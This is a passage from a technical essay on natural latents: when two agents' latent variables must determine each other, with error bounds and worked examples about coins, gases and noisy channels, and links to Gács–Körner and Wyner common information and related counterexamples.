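The left-hand side is the uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows M. The first term on the right is the mediation error, and the other two are redundancy errors. If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, then M determines R to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits. The agents' predictive distributions must still be exactly the same.

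*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem using only entropy and mutual information. Such a proof needs two steps.

1. H(R | M) equals I(R; X1 | M) + H(R | M, X1). The second term is at most H(R | X1), because also knowing M cannot increase the uncertainty.
2. I(R; X1 | M) is at most the information that R and X2 together give about X1. This is I(X1; X2 | M) + I(R; X1 | M, X2), and the last term is at most H(R | X2).

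Wentworth and Lorell use diagrams instead, as does the shorter treatment in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. They draw arrows from M to X1 and X2, then attach one copy of R to X1 and another to X2. Each attachment adds an error no larger than the uncertainty about R that remains once that part is known. Removing X1 and X2 leaves two copies of R that are independent given M. Since the copies are identical, M must determine R.

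### Two runs of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example uses Alice's model of the coin with much longer parts. X1 is a run of 1,000 flips, and X2 is another 1,000 of the same coin. R is the median of the first run, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, so it is a single bit: 1 if the run was mostly heads and 0 if it was mostly tails.

The first run determines R exactly. The second run nearly does, because both runs usually have the same median. If p is 0.7, both will almost certainly be mostly heads. The medians have a substantial chance of differing only if p is close to 1/2. After 1,000 flips, an estimate of p is accurate to within about 0.03, and p has a 6% chance of being that close to 1/2. In that range the median is nearly a toss-up, so the uncertainty should average about 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's exact calculation gives 0.058.

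Alice's latent p is an exact mediator, so ε_med is 0. With ε_red = 0.058, the theorem implies that p determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The researchers leave it as an exercise to tighten this bound to 0.058, which follows from the three-term inequality because one of the two redundancy errors is 0. A direct calculation puts the remaining uncertainty even lower, at about 0.041 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin.

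Bob models the same flips as draws from an urn. After 1,000 draws, the chance of each later colour depends only on how many black and white balls are then in the urn. Once those numbers are known, the first 1,000 results don't help predict the next 1,000. The urn's contents are therefore a mediator in Bob's model, and the theorem applies to them.

If the first run had k heads, the urn now holds k + 1 black balls out of 1,002. That count determines the median of the first run exactly. It determines the median of the second run to within 0.058 bits, so the sharper bound is exact here. Alice can therefore infer "mostly heads" from Bob's latent.

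The median is not a natural latent, though, because it is a poor mediator. It accounts for only 0.94 of the about 3.9 bits of information that the two runs share. Runs with 900 and 510 heads have the same median but lead to very different forecasts. Alice can be nearly sure of finding the median in Bob's latent, but she could not use it as her only latent.

### Why Alice has to round the bias

Alice can't get the same guarantee for p itself, because p is an exact mediator but not a redund, even approximately. A thousand flips of a roughly fair coin determine p with a standard deviation of 0.016. This roughly settles the first decimal digit but leaves infinitely many others open, so no finite number of extra bits would specify p. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* therefore treats the bias of a die as a natural latent only "to reasonable precision".

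Suppose Alice rounds p to the nearest tenth. The rounded bias has an entropy of about 3.4 bits, and either run of flips leaves only about 0.33 bits of uncertainty about it. Most of that uncertainty comes from values of p near a boundary, such as 0.55. So the rounded bias is a reasonable redund. But it is a worse mediator than p, because both runs contain information about where p lies within its interval. Given the rounded bias, the runs still share about 0.9 bits.

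Coarser rounding would reduce the redundancy error but increase the mediation error. More flips let Alice round more finely, but they don't remove this conflict, because redundancy always requires rounding much coarser than the error of her estimate, and mediation requires rounding no coarser than that error. As the runs get longer, the rounded bias can contain more and more bits, while the total error remains a substantial fraction of a bit. It is fair to call the bias a natural latent if we measure the error relative to the size of the latent, but this case is much less clean than the blocks.

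The difficulty arises because the bias can take a continuous range of values. If Alice thought the only possible biases were 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, no rounding would be needed. The bias would be an exact mediator, and either run would determine it to within a hundredth of a bit.

Alice also can't replace p with the exact number of heads in all 2,000 flips. Anyone who knows the total and the number in the first run can subtract to get the number in the second. Given the total, the runs share about 5.1 bits, more than they share when the total is unknown. Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example with many rolls of a die, where the exact frequencies and all the rolls but one reveal the missing roll. The last few digits of a latent can therefore stop it from mediating, even when they seem too small to matter.

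With an approximate redund, it is also unclear whose probabilities the theorem uses. An exact redund is a function of X1, so Bob can calculate it inside his own model. Alice's rounded p is not quite a function of the flips, and neither model contains both p and the urn. A reader of the same post asked about this. The suggested answer, described in the reply as "still a bit fishy conceptually", was to imagine one agent who reasons about both latents and treats them as independent given the observables. Alice can avoid the problem by using the rounded proportion of heads in the first run, which is a function of X1. The second run leaves about 0.46 bits of uncertainty about this rounded proportion, so any exact mediator leaves at most that much.

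### Temperature

Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas in a sealed container that has settled into equilibrium. X1 and X2 are the detailed states of two chunks of the gas, each small but containing a great many molecules. An observer could measure the temperature very precisely from either chunk, so the temperature, suitably rounded, is close to a redund. It is also close to a mediator if the chunks are far enough apart. Molecular collisions are chaotic, so once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds in one chunk are almost no help in predicting those in the other.

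If the observer is also unsure of the pressure, the natural latent is the pair of pressure and temperature. A less detailed redund, such as whether the gas is above 50°C, is a function of this pair, and the pair is a function of a more detailed mediator, such as the path of every molecule between the two chunks. If Bob tracks all those molecules but has never heard of temperature, Alice can still calculate the temperature from his latent.

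The chunks can also be separated in time, such as the state of the gas now (X1) and a minute later (X2). The energy of the molecules stays the same while their arrangement is thoroughly scrambled, so the energy is approximately a natural latent between the two states. Wentworth and Lorell expect the preserved part of the state to be approximately a natural latent in any process that randomises the rest.

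One reader of the earlier post objected that the chunks are not independent given temperature and pressure. Suppose one side of a room was warm and the other cold before the gas mixed. Because the laws of motion are deterministic, the molecules can now be only in arrangements that could have come from that starting point. An observer with unlimited computing power could therefore find connections between the chunks that no human could detect.

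This is right, but it weakens the theorem less than it might seem to. Mediation is a condition on each agent's own probabilities, so human observers can treat the chunks as independent given the temperature. The unlimited observer assigns different probabilities to the molecules, so it and a human do not agree on observables. Two unlimited observers could agree with each other. The temperature would not be a mediator for them, but it would still be nearly a redund, so any latent that accounted for all the connections between the chunks would nearly determine it.

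Even a complete description of the gas may not determine its temperature exactly. *Variables Don’t Represent The Physical World (And That’s OK)* makes this point but still predicts that a wide variety of minds will use temperature, which has great predictive power and can be measured quite precisely.

### If Bob has no useful mediator

The theorem covers Bob only if his latent accounts for the connection between X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell defend this condition by saying that people who build generative models typically aim for it. But Bob might be a neural network that nobody designed to have latents.

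*Why Care About Natural Latents?* shows that if some latent in Bob's model, or some combination of latents, mediates between the first hundred rolls of a die and the next hundred, it must encode Alice's estimate of the die's bias. A researcher studying the network would first have to find internal activity that mediates between the two sets of rolls. The researcher could then use the theorem to conclude what that activity contains, but the theorem doesn't show where to look or guarantee that the search will succeed.

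If Bob's latent is only a partial mediator, the guarantee is weaker, because the bound rises by one bit for every bit of connection the latent leaves unexplained. In the block example, suppose Bob has a table of probabilities and no latent, which is equivalent to having a constant latent. The whole bit is then unexplained, so the bound only limits the remaining uncertainty about the block to at most 1 bit, which is what an observer would have had anyway.

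An agent that reads X1 before forecasting X2 will find it harder to avoid having a mediator. It must retain some information from X1, and if its forecasts depend on X1 only through that information, the information is a mediator. An agent that uses Laplace's formula for the coin must keep a count of the heads, even though its model contains no coin or urn.

However, the agent might carry over a complete recording of X1, which is the trivial mediator from the proof of the converse. The theorem still holds, but it implies only that Alice's latent can be calculated from the data, which she already knew. Similarly, if a physicist tracks every molecule, the temperature is a function of the physicist's latent, but the physicist may not use it in reasoning, and the theorem doesn't limit how hard it would be to extract.

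Wentworth and Lorell expect real agents to use something smaller. A system with limited capacity has a reason to keep only the smallest mediator, since anything more would waste capacity. A system that must not depend on any single input has a reason to track the largest redund. A natural latent, when one exists, is both the smallest mediator and the largest redund. This argument is plausible for minds with limited memory, but they present it as an intuition, and it is not part of the proof.

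A different objection is that mediation is too strict a condition for ordinary concepts. For the concept of a human being to be a mediator, with individual people as the observables, people would have to be independent of one another given the concept. But children resemble other children in many ways, as do members of the same ethnic group, so the latent would need to include enough about all such groups to account for these similarities. The reader who raised this with Wentworth and Lorell called the result "very ugly" and thought that a concept should be a cluster of similar things instead.

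*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes natural latents as a low-level tool and expects everyday concepts such as cars and trees to be more complicated structures built from several of them. One candidate structure had two sets of latents, each natural over different variables once the other set was known. The theorem does not cover such structures, so its guarantee for the concept of temperature does not automatically extend to the concept of a tree.

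### If the agents split the observables differently

Suppose two cities each have a newspaper that reports the winner of a national election and the local weather. The papers are always right about the election, and the weather in one city is unrelated to the weather in the other. Alice splits the observables into two parts, with one newspaper in each. The winner of the election is a natural latent, since either paper reveals it and the papers are otherwise unrelated.

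Bob splits the observables by subject, with both election reports in the first part and both weather reports in the second. These parts are independent, so Bob's latent can be a constant. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every possible pair of newspapers, but Alice's latent is not a function of Bob's.

So the agents have to agree on the split as well as on the predictions. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on *some* split, and usually picture parts that are separated in space or time. A commenter on their earlier post gave a reason to expect agreement. An agent's sensors are in particular places at particular times, so its observations are already divided into local pieces. This would favour Alice's split over Bob's, but it doesn't settle how large the pieces should be.

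The size of the pieces matters. One roll of a die is little help in estimating its bias, but 500 rolls give a good estimate, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend dividing a thousand rolls into two halves. A commenter on another of their posts pointed out that a single atom of a dog doesn't show that it belongs to a dog, since it could just as well be part of a cat or an elephant. "This is a dog" becomes a redund only when the pieces are much larger, or are chosen specially, like those that make up the DNA.

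Another problem is that with too much freedom in choosing the pieces, almost any collection of things will turn out to have something in common. In one reader's example, three boxes of donuts have the same ratio of big to small, but only the first two have the same ratio of chocolate to vanilla. A latent that leaves out the flavours fails to account for the link between the first two boxes, and one that includes them cannot be worked out from the third. Another reader suggested treating size and flavour as separate observables, so that the size ratio could be natural over the sizes, but recognised that allowing any such division leads to this problem.

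### If an agent cares about something its sensors do not determine

In the earlier example of a room with one thermometer, the readings reveal only a + b, the room's extra warmth plus the thermometer's constant error. X1 is the first thousand readings and X2 is the next thousand. Alice's latent, the pair (a, b), is a mediator. If Bob's only latent is the total, Alice can recover the total from it but not *a*, which is probably what she cares about.

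More instruments would help her. If X1 comes from 100 thermometers and X2 from another 100, and all the errors are independent with a variance of 1, the average of either group gives *a* to within about 0.1. The warmth of the room, suitably rounded, is then an approximate redund. But many things people care about may have no such set of sensors. If the observables leave real uncertainty about a latent, this theorem gives no guarantee for it, however important it is to the agent.

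Information that appears in only one part is also excluded. In the block example, Alice might care whether X1 is 1 or 2, but Bob's latent could be a copy of X2, which carries no information about that distinction.

Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, asked Wentworth a related question. Pressure seems useful because people care about large-scale patterns, so would it still be a natural concept for someone who cared only about the exact position of one particle? Wentworth replied that it would. Someone predicting that particle's later position from earlier data on the gas will still find that pressure, temperature and volume summarise nearly all the information the earlier state contains about the later one. This is a good defence of the claim that pressure does not depend on anyone's goals. But the exact position this person cares about is not a redund, so it need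 not appear in anyone else's model.

The theorem also does not rank natural latents by importance. A commenter on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* objected that agents have a vast number of latents, most of which deserve no attention, and that the concept of natural latents does not identify the ones that matter. The post's author answered that a latent spread over more of space and time is more likely to matter to a given agent. What all the world's cats have in common is therefore more likely to matter than the genome of one cat, except to an agent that expects to be near that cat a lot. The commenter replied that what cats have in common may not be what matters most about them, and that a mouse needs to avoid the cat every time.

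The same commenter objected that two agents hardly ever see the same data. If one learned from spreadsheets A and AB and the other from B and AB, the first may need to explain something from A to an agent that has no latent for it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* partly answers this kind of worry by pointing out that the theorem requires agreement only about X1 and X2, however the agents came to agree, and lets them differ about everything else. That covers what both agents can predict from AB. It does not help the first agent convey what it learned from A alone, and the *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* author accepted that the model is oversimplified in this respect.

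## The most that any two agents are guaranteed to share

When a distribution has no natural latent, Alice can't be sure she can compute her whole latent from Bob's. There may still be something she can be sure of computing from it, and the results already proved determine exactly what that is.

### The exact answer

Suppose Alice can compute a quantity Z from Bob's latent whichever mediator he uses. His latent could be a copy of X1 or a copy of X2, so Z must be computable from either one alone, which makes it a redund. Conversely, every mediator determines every redund, so the redunds are exactly the quantities that Alice can always compute from Bob's latent.

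If two quantities are redunds, so is the pair. When X1 and X2 have finitely many values, combining all the redunds gives a single redund K, the common part, that determines all the others. Every latent that either agent could use determines K, and no information beyond K is certain to be in both agents' latents.

In the earlier example of two newspapers, suppose that two candidates are equally likely to win the election and that each paper prints a forecast of rain or sun instead of the local weather. The forecasts are unrelated to the election and match 90% of the time. The common part is the winner. Any latent that accounts for the connection between the papers must determine the winner. It must also contain something about the weather, because the forecasts are related, but no particular fact about the weather is in every such latent.

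### Finding the common part

Peter Gács and János Körner introduced the entropy of the common part, H(K), in 1973 as a measure of what two variables share, now called **Gács–Körner common information**. In *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, Yu and Tan (2022) introduce common information with the example of two sets of pictures, one of airplanes and one of unicorns, all against a blue sky. The common information should be the number of bits needed to describe the sky.

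We can find K by drawing a dot for each value of X1 and each value of X2, and a line between two dots if that pair of values has positive probability. If f1(X1) = f2(X2) always holds, the two functions agree at the ends of every line, so their shared value stays the same along any path of lines. It is therefore constant on each connected component, meaning each set of dots that paths link together. The component label is itself a redund, because either value alone determines which component the pair is in, so K is the component label.

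The graph records only which pairs are possible, not how probable they are. Suppose two thermometers show whole degrees from 0 to 40, and each reading on one can occur with the same reading or a neighbouring one on the other. Most pairs are impossible, but 0 can occur with 1, 1 with 2, and so on up to 40, so the whole graph is one component and K is a constant. Someone who reads one thermometer always knows the other to within a degree, yet no informative fact can be computed with certainty from each reading alone. Even "above 20" fails, because one thermometer can show 20 while the other shows 21.

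### The least that a mediator can carry

Aaron Wyner introduced **Wyner's common information**, written C below, in 1975. It is the smallest value of I(X1, X2; M) over all mediators M. In other words, C is the least information a latent can contain about the observables while accounting for all the dependence between them.

Wyner considered two machines that receive the same string of random bits but cannot communicate. Each can also add randomness of its own. One has to produce values of X1 and the other values of X2, so that a long series of pairs has very nearly the right joint distribution. Wyner proved that C is the number of shared bits they need per pair.

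The mutual information always lies between the two quantities:

H(K) ≤ I(X1; X2) ≤ C.

The first inequality holds because K is a function of each part, so I(X1; X2) = H(K) + I(X1; X2 | K), and the last term cannot be negative.

The second inequality is a case of *data processing*, the principle that information cannot increase as it passes along a chain. If M is any mediator, someone who knows M learns nothing more about X1 from X2, so I(X1; M) = I(X1; M, X2). I(X1; M, X2) is at least I(X1; X2) because it includes everything X2 reveals about X1. So M carries at least I(X1; X2) bits about X1 alone, and at least as many about X1 and X2 together.

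H(K) equals the mutual information exactly when I(X1; X2 | K) = 0, that is, when K is a mediator as well as a redund. Gács and Körner proved that the same condition governs how much two people can extract from long series of pairs. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) derives this result more quickly. Yu and Tan show that C equals the mutual information under the same condition. So an exact natural latent exists if and only if H(K) = C, as the LessWrong post *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out.

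In the newspaper example, H(K) is 1 bit, the mutual information is 1.531 bits and C is 1.873 bits. The election contributes 1 bit to each figure, and the differences between the figures come from the forecasts.

### A noisy copy

For the forecasts alone, X1 is a fair bit and X2 equals it with probability 0.9, so the two matching pairs have probability 0.45 each and the other two have 0.05 each. All four pairs are possible, so the graph has one component and the common part contains 0 bits.

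Someone who knows X1 still has 0.1 × log2 10 + 0.9 × log2(1/0.9) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X2. The mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

Wyner's minimal mediator is a hidden fair bit M. X1 and X2 are copies of M, each flipped independently with probability a. They disagree when exactly one is flipped, which has probability 2a(1 − a). This must equal 0.1, so a is about 0.053. X1 and X2 have a joint entropy of 1.469 bits. Given M, they are independent and each has an entropy of 0.298 bits, so their joint entropy falls to 0.596 bits. M therefore carries 1.469 − 0.596 = 0.873 bits about them, and Wyner proved that no mediator carries less.

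Suppose Alice's latent is X1 and Bob's is X2. Both are mediators, and Alice and Bob agree about every observable, but neither latent determines the other. Each leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other.

The data processing inequality still requires every mediator to carry at least 0.531 bits about each of X1 and X2. Bob's latent carries exactly 0.531 bits about X1, so no higher minimum is possible. All agents who explain this pair must have at least that much information about each part, but there is no informative fact about the pair that all their latents determine. Similarly, every majority on a committee of three has at least two members, but no member belongs to every majority.

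In the coin example, the second result is a noisier copy of the first, matching it with probability 2/3. The mutual information between the two results is 0.082 bits, but C is 0.430 bits, so any latent that explains their correlation must carry at least five times as much information about them as they carry about each other. Alice's latent, the bias p, carries 0.476 bits about the two results, close to the minimum. Bob's latent, the urn after the first draw, carries 1 bit.

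### Why a little noise removes the common part

If every value of X1 can occur with every value of X2, the graph has a line from every X1 dot to every X2 dot. It then has only one component, so the common part is constant no matter how strongly X1 and X2 are correlated.

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* starts with an exact copy of a fair bit and replaces it, 1% of the time, with a fresh toss of a fair coin. The common part vanishes at once, while the other two quantities barely change:

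| X1 and X2 | Common part | Mutual information | Wyner's C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a fair bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% of copies replaced at random | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| Copy that matches 90% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| First two results of the coin | 0 | 0.082 | 0.430 |

*An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes that Wyner's quantity is a continuous function of the probabilities, but Gács and Körner's is not. An agent that raises one probability from 0 to 0.000001 can lose the entire common part.

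Most real measurements have noise of this kind. If two instruments have normally distributed errors, any pair of readings is possible. Likewise, any run of a thousand coin flips can follow any other, so the exact theorem guarantees nothing about the coin, and only the version that allows errors is useful.

Allowing small errors doesn't always help, however. Suppose Alice sees the first bit of each pair in a long series of independent noisy pairs, and Bob sees the second. Without communicating, they try to compute the same string. Gács and Körner showed that if the chance that their strings differ is close to zero, the length of the string per pair must be close to zero too.

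The agents cannot even settle on one shared fair bit. If X1 and X2 match 90% of the time, no function of X1 has a correlation above 0.8 with any function of X2. Hans Witsenhausen proved in 1975 that more independent pairs do not raise this limit. Two fair bits with a correlation of 0.8 agree only 90% of the time, so even with a million pairs, Alice and Bob can do no better than each reading out their first bit. Long runs of coin flips are different because a single bias affects all of them, so every flip improves the estimate of it.

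### How close an approximate latent can come

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a sequel to the post on the two classical answers, derives a rule for the errors of any latent Λ. The *mediation error* is again I(X1; X2 | Λ). The *redundancy errors* here are I(Λ; X2 | X1) and I(Λ; X1 | X2), which measure what each part would add to the other's information about Λ. They are never larger than the errors H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2) used earlier, because they ignore any uncertainty about Λ that the observables cannot resolve. For every distribution,

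sum of the redundancy errors = I(X1, X2; Λ) − I(X1; X2) + mediation error.

If Λ is an exact mediator, the last term is 0 and the first term on the right is at least C, so the redundancy errors must add up to at least C − I(X1; X2). For the 90% copy, this bound is 0.342 bits. Wyner's hidden bit divides that total equally, 0.171 bits for each part. A latent that copies X1 has no error from X1 but an error of 0.469 bits from X2.

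For two normally distributed readings with a positive correlation ρ, the two redundancy errors of an exact mediator total at least log2(1 + ρ) bits. As ρ approaches 1, this minimum rises towards 1 bit, or half a bit for each error. But if the readings are identical, either one is a natural latent and the error is 0. So an exact mediator has its largest redundancy errors when the readings are almost identical.

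The same half-bit explains why Alice had trouble rounding the bias of her coin. After one long run of flips, a second run of equal length halves the variance of her estimate. This gives her half a bit of information about p, whether each run has a thousand flips or a million.

Accepting some mediation error reduces the redundancy errors. If ρ is close to 1, the best compromise makes all three errors about 0.21 bits, and no latent can make all three smaller. Two observers with different views can share an exact common part, as the readers of the two newspapers do, so *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* goes too far in concluding that such observers never have exactly the same concept. Its conclusion is right for normally distributed readings, but the remaining error matters less as the correlation rises, because the mutual information grows without limit while the error stays below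 a quarter of a bit.

### Is there always a largest approximate redund?

The common part is an exact redund that contains all the others. Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty on LessWrong for a proof that something similar holds for approximate redunds. Such a theorem would have given Alice a single latent containing nearly all the information about the observables that any approximate redund contains.

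Call Γ an ε-redund if both of its redundancy errors are at most ε. The problem asks for a latent Ω that meets three conditions:

- Ω is itself approximately a redund.
- For every ε-redund Γ, someone who knows Ω learns almost nothing more about Γ from the observables.
- Ω is nearly a function of the observables.

Wentworth and Lorell wanted the errors in these conditions to be small multiples of ε, such as 2ε or 3ε, for every distribution. One obvious candidate for Ω, the combination of all the ε-redunds, works when ε is 0, but otherwise each redund can add its own error.

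Grisha Pochuev posted a counterexample as a comment. X1 is a random string of n bits. X2 is a copy of X1, except that with probability ε the whole copy is blank. Each bit is an ε-redund, because X1 determines it and X2 does too unless the copy is blank. Ω must therefore nearly determine every bit.

Ω could record the string even when X2 is blank. X2 then misses n bits with probability ε, so the redundancy error is nε. With a thousand bits and ε = 0.001, the error is one bit, a thousand times that of each single-bit redund. Alternatively, Ω could copy X2, blanks included. X1 does not show whether X2 is blank, so 0.0114 bits of uncertainty remain, about 11 times ε. This multiple grows without limit as ε shrinks. Pochuev proves that no choice of Ω keeps the errors within fixed multiples of ε, even without the third condition.

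The second option leaves room for a weaker theorem, in which the errors could be somewhat larger than a multiple of ε but would not depend on n. An earlier commenter on the post proposed an example that would rule out this theorem too, using many independent noisy copies, but did not prove one step. That step follows from the fact that the common part of a noisy copy is zero.

The answer to the problem as Wentworth and Lorell posed it is no. A counterexample is n independent pairs of bits that each match 99.9% of the time. The first bit of each pair is a redund with an error of 0.0114 bits, so Ω must nearly determine all n first bits. Because the pairs are independent, Ω's redundancy errors on the separate pairs add up to no more than its total error. If the total stayed below a fixed limit as n grew, the error on a typical pair would shrink towards 0. But a latent with almost no redundancy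 error on a noisy pair carries almost no information about that pair, so Ω could not determine the first bit of a typical pair. The total error therefore has to grow with the number of pairs.

They had said they might pay part of the bounty for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out similar theorems. Their post shows no reply to Pochuev.

A positive answer would also have solved their other bounty problem. Some approximate natural latents contain randomness of their own, and the problem asks whether a latent that is nearly a function of the observables can always replace them with errors of similar size. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and a colleague found a flaw in it. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) offers a substitute for the failed step, using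 a different measure of error. The numerical evidence still supports the conjecture. In searches over binary variables, *Small steps towards proving stochastic deterministic natural* found that the replacement latent's total error was never more than about 1.82 times the original's. The methods of *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* settle the question only for normal distributions.

The commenter who proposed the noisy copies also suggested rescuing the largest redund by letting its permitted error grow with the amount of shared information it contains. Both counterexamples are compatible with this version, because in each, a copy of X1 has an error proportional to n but also contains shared information proportional to n. The suggestion has no proof yet, and it would allow Alice's and Bob's latents to differ by many bits when they have a lot in common.

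## What survives when agreement is only approximate

Real agents rarely meet exactly the conditions for sharing a latent. Alice's latent may not quite be a redund, Bob's may not quite be a mediator, or the two agents may give slightly different probabilities to the observables. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for the first two errors but not the third. Two agents whose predictions are close by a standard measure can have natural latents with almost nothing in common.

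### Errors over many observables

With two parts, a mediator determines a redund to within the mediation error plus two redundancy errors. The same bound holds with many parts if each one alone determines the redund, because we can pick any two and ignore the rest.

Many latents meet only a weaker condition. For example, any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a die give almost the same estimate of its bias as all 1,000, but a single roll does not. The general theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's first write-up requires only that all the parts but one give the latent, whichever part is left out. The theorem's error bound grows with the number of parts.

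Let M be an exact mediator and R a function of the observables. The uncertainty about R given M is at most the sum of the leave-one-out errors, where each error is the uncertainty about R when only one part of the observables is missing. To see why, suppose someone who knows M learns the parts one at a time. Because the parts are independent given M, each new part gives them no more information about R than it would if they already had all the others. That information is at most the leave-one-out error for that part. Someone who has every part knows R, so adding these bounds gives the result.

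Suppose Alice flips her coin 2,001 times, with every bias p equally likely, and R is whether most of the flips are heads. Someone who has seen all but one of the flips is unsure of R only if those 2,000 flips split evenly. Every number of heads from 0 to 2,000 is equally likely, so a tie has probability 1/2,001, and it leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Each leave-one-out error is therefore only 1/2,001 bit, but the 2,001 errors add up to exactly 1 bit. The bound is then useless, since R has only 1 bit of entropy.

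If we group the flips into a run of 1,000 and a run of 1,001, either run determines R to within about 0.029 bits, so the two-part theorem guarantees that p determines R to within 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping for this reason and expect it to give much better bounds in most cases.

A better proof could not eliminate the growth. Suppose Alice is certain that the coin is fair. The flips are then independent, so a constant is a mediator, and it leaves the full bit of uncertainty about R. Yet any 2,000 of the flips determine R unless they are tied, which happens 1.8% of the time, so the leave-one-out error is only 0.018 bits. With more flips, that error shrinks towards 0 while the uncertainty given the mediator stays at 1 bit. If the flips are instead grouped into two halves, either half leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about R, so R is far from being a redund.

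### Tiny mixtures

The theorem also requires Alice's and Bob's predictive distributions to be identical. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to relax this requirement by showing that the difference between two natural latents is at most some multiple of the latents' own errors plus the KL divergence between the agents' predictions. In 2024 they found a counterexample, which they called "tiny mixtures".

A sender puts a million random bits, X1, into a channel, and a string X2 comes out. The channel is either perfect, in which case X2 is a copy of X1, or useless, in which case X2 is another million random bits, independent of X1. Alice is almost sure that the channel is perfect and gives a probability of 2^−50, about one in a quadrillion, to its being useless. Bob's probabilities are the reverse of Alice's.

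Alice expects to see a matching pair of strings. Bob gives any particular matching pair about 2^−50 times the probability that Alice does, because he gives a perfect channel a probability of only about 2^−50. Alice therefore expects that encoding the pair with Bob's predictions would take about 50 more bits than with her own. By the same argument for pairs that don't match, Bob expects that using Alice's predictions would take about 50 extra bits. This looks small next to strings of a million bits.

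Alice can use X1 as her latent. It is an exact mediator, and X2 determines it unless the channel is useless, so its redundancy error is about 2^−50 times a million bits, or roughly a billionth of a bit. Bob can use a constant. It is an exact redund, and its mediation error is the mutual information he expects between the strings, which is also about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are very nearly natural, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

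Changing the numbers can make the failure as bad as we like. With strings of N bits and doubts of 2^−k, the KL divergence is about k bits, the errors of the latents are about N/2^k, and the latents differ by N bits. For example, if N is 2^(k/2), the errors approach zero as k grows, while the difference between the latents grows exponentially with the KL divergence.

### Is the disagreement really small?

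One reply is that KL divergence is the wrong measure of closeness here. The total variation distance between the agents' predictions is almost 1, its maximum, because Alice is nearly certain that the strings will match and Bob that they won't. The disagreement would also be short-lived. Each matching bit doubles Bob's odds on a perfect channel, so after 50 matches he would think the two kinds of channel equally likely, and after 60 he would favour the perfect one by about a thousand to one. But Wentworth and Lorell are reluctant to give up KL divergence, because it fits the rest of information theory and they hope to connect their results with thermodynamics.

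Total variation does support a guarantee. Suppose Alice has an exact redund with m possible values, so she is certain that f1(X1) = f2(X2). If Bob's predictions are within a small total variation distance τ of hers, he gives a probability of at most τ to the two being unequal. Fano's inequality, a standard result that converts a chance of error into bits, then limits the uncertainty about f1(X1) that X2 leaves in Bob's model to

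h(τ) + τ log2(m − 1),

where h(τ) is the entropy of an event with probability τ. Since X1 determines f1(X1) exactly, every exact mediator in Bob's model determines Alice's latent to within the same limit. For the earlier table of two blocks, m is 2, so a distance of 0.01 leaves at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the block.

The second term grows with the size of the latent, so a disagreement that is harmless for a one-bit latent can matter for a large one. In the channel example, if Bob now thinks the channel is 99.9% likely to be perfect while Alice keeps her doubt of 2^−50, the KL divergence is below 0.04 bits in both directions. Bob could use an exact mediator as his latent, consisting of the string itself if the channel is perfect and a blank if it is useless. By his probabilities, this leaves an average of 1,000 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, but the uncertainty is all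 or nothing. Alice can read her latent directly from Bob's 99.9% of the time, and otherwise she learns nothing about it from his.

### Latents that survive a change of mind

Several readers of the counterexample doubted that natural latents *should* be stable under small changes in the probabilities. For example, a short paper reporting a decisive experiment could replace one theory of the brain with another, and a physical system can change completely at a phase transition. This is a reasonable argument for letting Alice and Bob have different latents, since they expect very different things from the channel, but it doesn't help either of them translate the other's latent.

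A more useful reply is that an agent with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a separate model for each and weigh the two, instead of forming one latent for the mixture. In this case, both agents can use the same latent, defined as the string if X1 and X2 match and "no match" otherwise. Alice expects it to be a string and Bob expects "no match", but for each of them it is a natural latent with an error of less than a trillionth of a bit. It differs from their original latents only in cases that one of them considers almost impossible. The counterexample therefore shows that agents with similar predictions can choose very different natural latents, but not that they have to.

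Wentworth and Lorell found something similar with a general recipe called resampling. It draws a new X1 from its distribution given the actual X2, draws a new X2 given the actual X1, and uses the two new strings together as the latent. If the new strings are identical, both agents conclude that X1 and X2 were also that string. If they differ, Bob learns almost nothing, while Alice still expects at least one of them to match something that went through the channel. The agents disagree about which values to expect, and the amounts of information in their latents still differ by about a million bits. But they nearly agree about what a given value implies about the observables, with a difference of only about 100 bits on average. Wentworth and Lorell did not know whether this holds beyond the example.

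*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* considers an agent whose predictions are a weighted average of several distributions. It proves that if a latent is natural for the average, with errors that do not change when the weights change slightly, then it is approximately natural for each distribution separately. The motivating example is redness, which might be a natural latent over the parts of a red car and also over the parts of a red marker.

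The error for one distribution can be as large as the error for the average divided by that distribution's weight. Dividing by 2^−50 turns a billionth of a bit into a million bits. Alice's original latent, X1, has an error this large if the channel is useless. The theorem is more informative about hypotheses to which the agent gives substantial weight. If a hypothesis has a weight of 10%, its error is at most ten times the error for the average.

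### Comparing descriptions instead of probabilities

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) avoids the problem by replacing probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that favours the hypotheses with the shortest programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y.

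The observables are now particular strings, x1 to xn, with no distribution over them. An agent compresses them into a shared part Λ and a private part for each string, so that a given computer can rebuild each string from Λ and its private part. The two conditions become:

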